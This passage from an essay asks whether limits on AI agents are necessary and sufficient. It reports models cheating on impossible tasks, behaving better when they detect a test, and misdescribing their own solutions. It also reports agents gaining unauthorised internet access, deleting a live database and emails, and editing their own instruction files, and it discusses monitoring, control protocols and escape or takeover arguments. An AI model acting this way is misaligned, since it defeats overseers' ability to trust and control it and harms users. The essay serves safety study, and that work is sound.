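$$\text{loss}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i,\qquad \text{perplexity}=e^{\text{loss}}$$

A model has a perplexity of 4 if it gives every correct token a probability of one quarter, and 2 if it gives each a probability of one half. Pachocki would measure perplexity after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and before reinforcement learning.

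Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he published Anthropic's own loss figures, offered to work on shared measures and called loss an excellent research tool. But he sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit, described in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

Loss doesn't reflect what models gain from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137 on Anthropic's measure of capability, against o3's 149, so a limit on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also thinks labs could easily game the measure, for example by changing their training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. And if a limit covered only pretraining, labs would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers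 more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its thousands of reinforcement-learning environments contributed to recent incidents.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov gives an early estimate of how much progress would continue under such a limit, based on reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did among the best open models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the same held for the leading labs, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it would, especially if a cap gave labs a stronger reason to improve models in other ways.

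Kaplan would therefore also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. It is harder to game all these measures at once than to game loss alone, but a model that detected it was being tested could still deliberately do badly on some of them.

Limiting an agent's capability doesn't fix a flawed objective, but it may leave the agent too weak to pursue its proxy goal to the point where further progress does more harm than good. It also keeps the gap between the agent and its overseers smaller, which matters because overseers did badly in experiments against much stronger opponents. A capability limit doesn't prevent harm that takes little skill, however. The Replit agent was able to delete a company's live database simply because it had permission to change the database and didn't follow instructions.

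## Are the constraints needed, and would they be enough?

Nearly every limit described so far makes an agent slower, less useful or more expensive, so developers have good reason to ask whether the limits are necessary. Some people think ordinary training already gives models decent values, which would make strict limits mostly unnecessary. Others think agents need limits, and that these will work for the systems developers are likely to build soon. The most pessimistic expect the limits to fail once agents become capable enough.

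### Do models already have good enough values?

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made the optimistic case in *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023). They argue that nearly everything people write reflects human values, and that these values can't be very complicated, since almost everyone in a society understands them. A model should therefore learn them early in training, before it is capable enough to deceive anyone. Developers can also inspect and adjust every part of a network, which parents can't do with a child's brain.

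Anthropic's assessments give this view some support. The company runs an automated audit in which one model tests another in many scenarios and a judge model scores the results. In July 2026, Anthropic described Claude Opus 5 as its most aligned model so far on this audit, but in September it reported that Mythos 5.1 showed slightly more misaligned behaviour overall than a recent Opus model.

Anthropic also gives models tasks that they can't complete honestly. *Reward Hacking* summarises how often two of them cheated:

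| Impossible task | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding, with an instruction not to cheat | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Using a computer, with an instruction not to cheat | 31.6% | 3.8% |

These rates are high because cheating is the only way to pass the tasks. More importantly for the optimists, although Mythos Preview cut corners on the work people gave it, Anthropic found no clear case of it deceiving anyone for reasons unrelated to its task, and no sign of unexpected coherent goals.

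The newest results are harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as one underlying model with different safeguards. In tests reported in peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time in a set of environments that tempt models to cheat, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. But in one environment where Fable 5.2 often cheated, adding a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut its rate from 34% to 7%. The same line hardly affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%.

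peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. Still, it suggests that Fable 5.2's good score comes partly from spotting obvious traps. Fable 5.2 also gave false descriptions of some of its solutions, and seemed to lie and exploit weak marking about as often as Opus 5.5.

Anthropic's measurements raise a similar doubt. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the company's report on Mythos 5.2, in which a judge model used tools that read the network's internal activity and found that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts. The figures for Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 were 36%, 35% and 32%. cheema complains that Anthropic barely estimates how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. A model that recognises a test might behave exactly as it would elsewhere, which is the aim set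 out in Claude's written principles, or it might behave much better during the test.

Behaviour outside the intended test conditions is therefore especially informative. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious. Most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so dividing four by 481 million would not give a meaningful failure rate. Anthropic identified two recurring faults: the models tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real, and they were willing to do harm in narrow pursuit of a task.

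### Are the errors purposeful?

Another argument for optimism is that a confused agent is less dangerous than one that steadily pursues the wrong goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by giving models the same task repeatedly. They divided the errors into bias, which is the same on every attempt, and variance, which is the scatter between attempts:

$$\text{incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}}$$

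Suppose two agents should each put 100 litres in a tank. One always puts in 120, so its incoherence is 0. The other puts in 80 half the time and 120 the other half. Its average squared error is the same, but its incoherence is 1 because its errors average to zero.

Hägele and colleagues found that errors became more incoherent as models spent longer reasoning and acting, across the tasks and leading models they tested. In several settings, though not all, larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. They conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a misaligned goal.

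This makes a long, patient plot against people less likely, but limits are still needed, since permissions and isolation also prevent accidents. The incoherence measure can also miss purposeful behaviour when an agent is inconsistent between attempts but very determined within one. In the UK test, Mythos 5 acted against outsiders in nine of 43 runs. If we score those runs 1 and the others 0, and treat all 43 as attempts at one task, the incoherence is 79%. Yet in the worst run, the model was persistent enough to set up fake accounts.

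Anthropic doesn't rely on good values alone either. In April 2026, it rated the overall risk from misalignment as very low, though higher than for earlier models. By September, its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 rated the risk of catastrophic harm "low". In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees with that rating for the newest model, but thinks such judgements ultimately come down to "vibes".

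The reasoning behind the rating is in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which argues that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped notice. Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist. The safeguards listed include monitoring, isolation and human review of code, so even this fairly optimistic assessment includes limits on what the models can do. The report has had little outside scrutiny. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based only on the report itself. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but didn't redact anything.

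### Limits as a second line of defence

Google DeepMind's approach includes safeguards in case training fails. Shah and colleagues would first try to give a model the intended goals, using AI systems to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. They would then treat the trained model like an employee who might be working against the company. The model would have access only to what it needed. A monitor that uses little compute would check its outputs and pass suspicious ones to a more capable monitor that uses more.

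A red team would test these defences by training or prompting the model to attempt harm, then checking whether the safeguards stopped it. Unlike waiting for misbehaviour, this tests the safeguards even if the model would not have misbehaved unprompted.

Several imperfect defences can be strong together if they fail for different reasons. Suppose training produces a badly misaligned agent 5% of the time, monitoring misses 5% of such agents, and isolation fails to contain 5% of those. If the failures are independent, harm occurs in about one case in 8,000. But if there is also a 1% chance of a misaligned agent skilled enough to get past both monitoring and isolation, the risk is at least one in 100, and slightly improving each defence against less skilled agents hardly reduces it.

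Shah and colleagues' plan therefore depends on progress being fairly continuous. If capabilities don't jump suddenly as developers add computing power and research effort, developers can find the flaws in their defences before a much stronger system exploits them. The plan covers systems at about the level of the top 1% of skilled adults across many non-physical tasks. It leaves new risks from superintelligence, and goals that drift over time, to later research. It is a serious case that limits can work for now, but it doesn't extend to every future agent.

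The 2026 incidents partly support this. The models in the UK test and in Anthropic's four cases already had a way to reach the internet, so none of them had to break out of a well-built barrier. These failures are easy to correct, but they also show that a limit can fail long before an agent is clever enough to defeat a well-built one.

Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, argues that we should expect only limited success. A useful general agent has to set its own subgoals, change its plans and keep learning, and the same abilities allow it to deceive and disobey. Minai would settle for behaviour that is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects, which is roughly what we expect from well-behaved people and trained animals.

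That standard is less reassuring for an agent that takes a million actions a day, since even 0.01% of them is 100. People also restrain one another partly because nobody is vastly more capable than everyone else, whereas Minai expects general AI to be able to outthink us. I therefore think the comparison with people strengthens the case for outside limits. Minai's trade-off may also be too strict. He thinks even a robot waiter would need all thirteen abilities on his list, including the motivation to pursue its own goals, but coding agents already do useful work on goals that people choose for them.

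Minai's concern about lifelong learning has more support. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026) cites a report of an agent that scheduled a nightly job to add instructions to the file guiding its behaviour. People noticed the change two weeks later. In another case, software condensed an agent's memory and dropped an instruction to ask before acting, and the agent began deleting its user's emails. An agent that was aligned when its developers tested it may not remain aligned.

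### Why limits might fail on a capable agent

The pessimistic argument starts with the kind of work people most want from AI, such as curing cancer:

1. People can describe a cure but not the steps that lead to one, so they have to specify the task by its outcome.
2. The agent will meet obstacles that nobody foresaw. It can't have a stored response to all of them, so it must be able to work out which actions still lead to the outcome.
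3. It has to learn new facts and skills along the way, so the agent that finishes the project is different from the one its developers tested.
4. Many different goals would have produced the same good behaviour in training, so the agent probably has one that its developers didn't intend.
5. The project takes the equivalent of years of human work, with many chances to do something irreversible, and people can't check everything without losing most of the benefit.
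6. An agent this capable could probably escape realistic security and pursue its own goal, with catastrophic results.

The second step can be stated more precisely. Let *a* be the agent's early actions, *s* the later state of the world and *g* its goal. A goal that concerns only outcomes roughly satisfies

$$I(a;\,g\mid s)\le\varepsilon$$

where *I* measures how much one thing tells you about another, and ε is small. Once you know how things turned out, knowing what the agent did along the way tells you almost nothing more about whether it succeeded. "Find a cure" fits this description. "Treat the patients kindly" doesn't, because it depends on how the agent behaves on the way to the cure.

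Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reach a similar conclusion about superintelligence in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They stress that developers grow AI systems through training and don't design their goals. Evolution similarly favoured people who sought out energy-rich food, but their descendants invented sweeteners with no calories. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to have similarly strange goals and little use for humanity in achieving them. They also argue that developers get only one real attempt, because safety methods have to work on the first system that could overpower humanity, but developers can test them only on systems that couldn't. They therefore want an international halt to developing superintelligence.

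The argument for strict limits depends heavily on the claim that valuable open-ended work requires robust pursuit of a goal. If that claim is true, an agent good at getting around scientific obstacles may also try to get around a permission rule. Otherwise, people could get the cure from question-answering systems and narrow services, and the argument's later steps would matter much less.

Current models give this claim considerable support on tasks that last hours or days. Anthropic reports that its newest model solved two open problems in black hole physics and, in 30 hours, turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. Such work requires a system to keep going when its first approach fails. The recklessness in the cybersecurity incidents looks like the same persistence without enough restraint.

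But a model can work on a physics problem for 30 hours and have no goal left once it finishes, so persistence on a task doesn't show that it has a lasting goal of its own. The second step shows that an agent must be able to pursue the outcome people gave it, but the sixth requires it to pursue an outcome they don't want and to put that ahead of staying within its limits. A surgeon can search hard for a way to save a patient without ever considering stealing a kidney. Pessimists can reply that training instils such restraints as imprecisely as it instils goals, and Mythos 5's willingness to attack people it said would be harmed supports this reply.

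Nobody has yet shown that a trained model has a harmful goal that lasts from one task to the next. A project lasting years would be a much harder test, because the agent would have to remember its aims and adapt them as it learned. The argument gives good reason to expect limits to weaken as agents become more capable and projects get longer, but we can't use it to predict when they would fail.

### What would let developers relax the limits?

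Developers would need limits much less if they could reliably give an agent the right goal, or check which goal it had.

One approach to the first is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues proposed in 2016. As in the off-switch game, the robot's objective is to do what is best for a person without knowing what that is, but here it learns from the person's choices. If θ stands for what the person values, the robot updates its beliefs after seeing an action *a*:

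$$P(\theta\mid a)\propto P(a\mid\theta)\,P(\theta)$$

The difficulty is *P*(*a* | θ), the robot's model of how people act on their values. Suppose someone values health but finds burgers hard to resist, and over ten meals chooses seven burgers and three salads. The robot starts by treating health and taste as equally likely to be what she cares about most, and assumes people choose what they value 90% of the time. After the ten meals, it calculates odds of 6,561 to 1 that she cares most about taste. If it instead knew that health-minded people like her choose burgers 70% of the time, it would put the chance that she cares most about health at 82%. With the wrong model, more evidence can make the robot more confident in the wrong answer, and so less likely to defer.

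The robot can't learn the right model from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that someone who competently pursues a goal behaves exactly like someone who wants the opposite and always makes the worst possible choice for getting it. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve this, so the robot needs some assumptions about people that don't come from watching them.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) made the method work on a much larger problem. Its assistant helped people build structures in Minecraft without being told which of more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible structures they wanted. In a study with human players, the assistant significantly reduced the number of actions they had to take. But a Minecraft building is far easier to infer than what someone wants from a career or a medical treatment, and people's stated wishes in those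 areas often conflict with what they do. Language models have much more information about such conflicts, but that doesn't guarantee they will act on what people value.

Reading a model's goals from its internals would help even if training had gone wrong. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues deliberately trained a model to exploit flaws in the systems that score AI answers, and to hide this. Four teams then investigated the model without being told its objective. Three teams found it, using a mixture of internal readings, questioning and searches of the training data. The fourth team had no access to the model's weights or training data and did not find it.

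This is encouraging, but the researchers had planted a single objective, and the training data contained clues to it. A goal that arose by accident might leave no such clues, and nobody would already know the goal and be able to check whether an audit had missed it. In newer models, internal readings can identify particular states, such as when Mythos 5.2 treats a situation as a test. Anthropic also found signs in them that Mythos 5 recognised some of its reckless actions as transgressive. Neither reading reveals what the model would pursue in a situation that nobody has tried.

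The evidence would be much stronger if auditors could examine dozens of models, some trained to hide their goals, and correctly predict from the models' internals alone which would misbehave in an unfamiliar setting. If such predictions stayed accurate as models became more capable, developers would have a reason other than good behaviour in tests to relax the limits.
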